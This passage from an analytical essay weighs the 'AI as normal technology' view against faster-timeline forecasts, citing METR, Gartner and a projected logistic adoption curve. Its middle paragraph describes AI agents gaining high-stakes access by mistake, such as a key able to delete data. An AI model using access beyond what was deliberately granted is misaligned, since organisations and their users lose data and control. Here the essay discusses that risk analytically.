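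In a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology unless far more general systems arrived, and that the result would not be normal if such systems came soon. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions alone or control critical systems. The next month, Kokotajlo's group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. METR's finding that progress has sped up since October 2025 supports an earlier date.

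Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for permissions that an organisation grants deliberately. A bank's lawyers can delay an agent that approves loans, but not a permission nobody knows about, such as the PocketOS key's power to delete data. So even while organisations are slow to use agents for high-stakes tasks, agents can gain high-stakes access by mistake, and an attacker can exploit that access whether or not the organisation uses it.

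Some of Gartner's forecasts could help test the two views. Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028, but this is a weak test if a government qualifies by automating parking permits in one office. The forecast for IT operations is a better test, because agents that repair a company's systems with little supervision usually need powerful credentials. If 1% of organisations use agents this way at the end of 2026 and the share follows a logistic curve to 50% at the end of 2030, it should be about 3% at the end of 2027 and 9% at the end of 2028. A much lower share at the end of 2028 would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while a much higher one would suggest that competition is overcoming the obstacles they describe.
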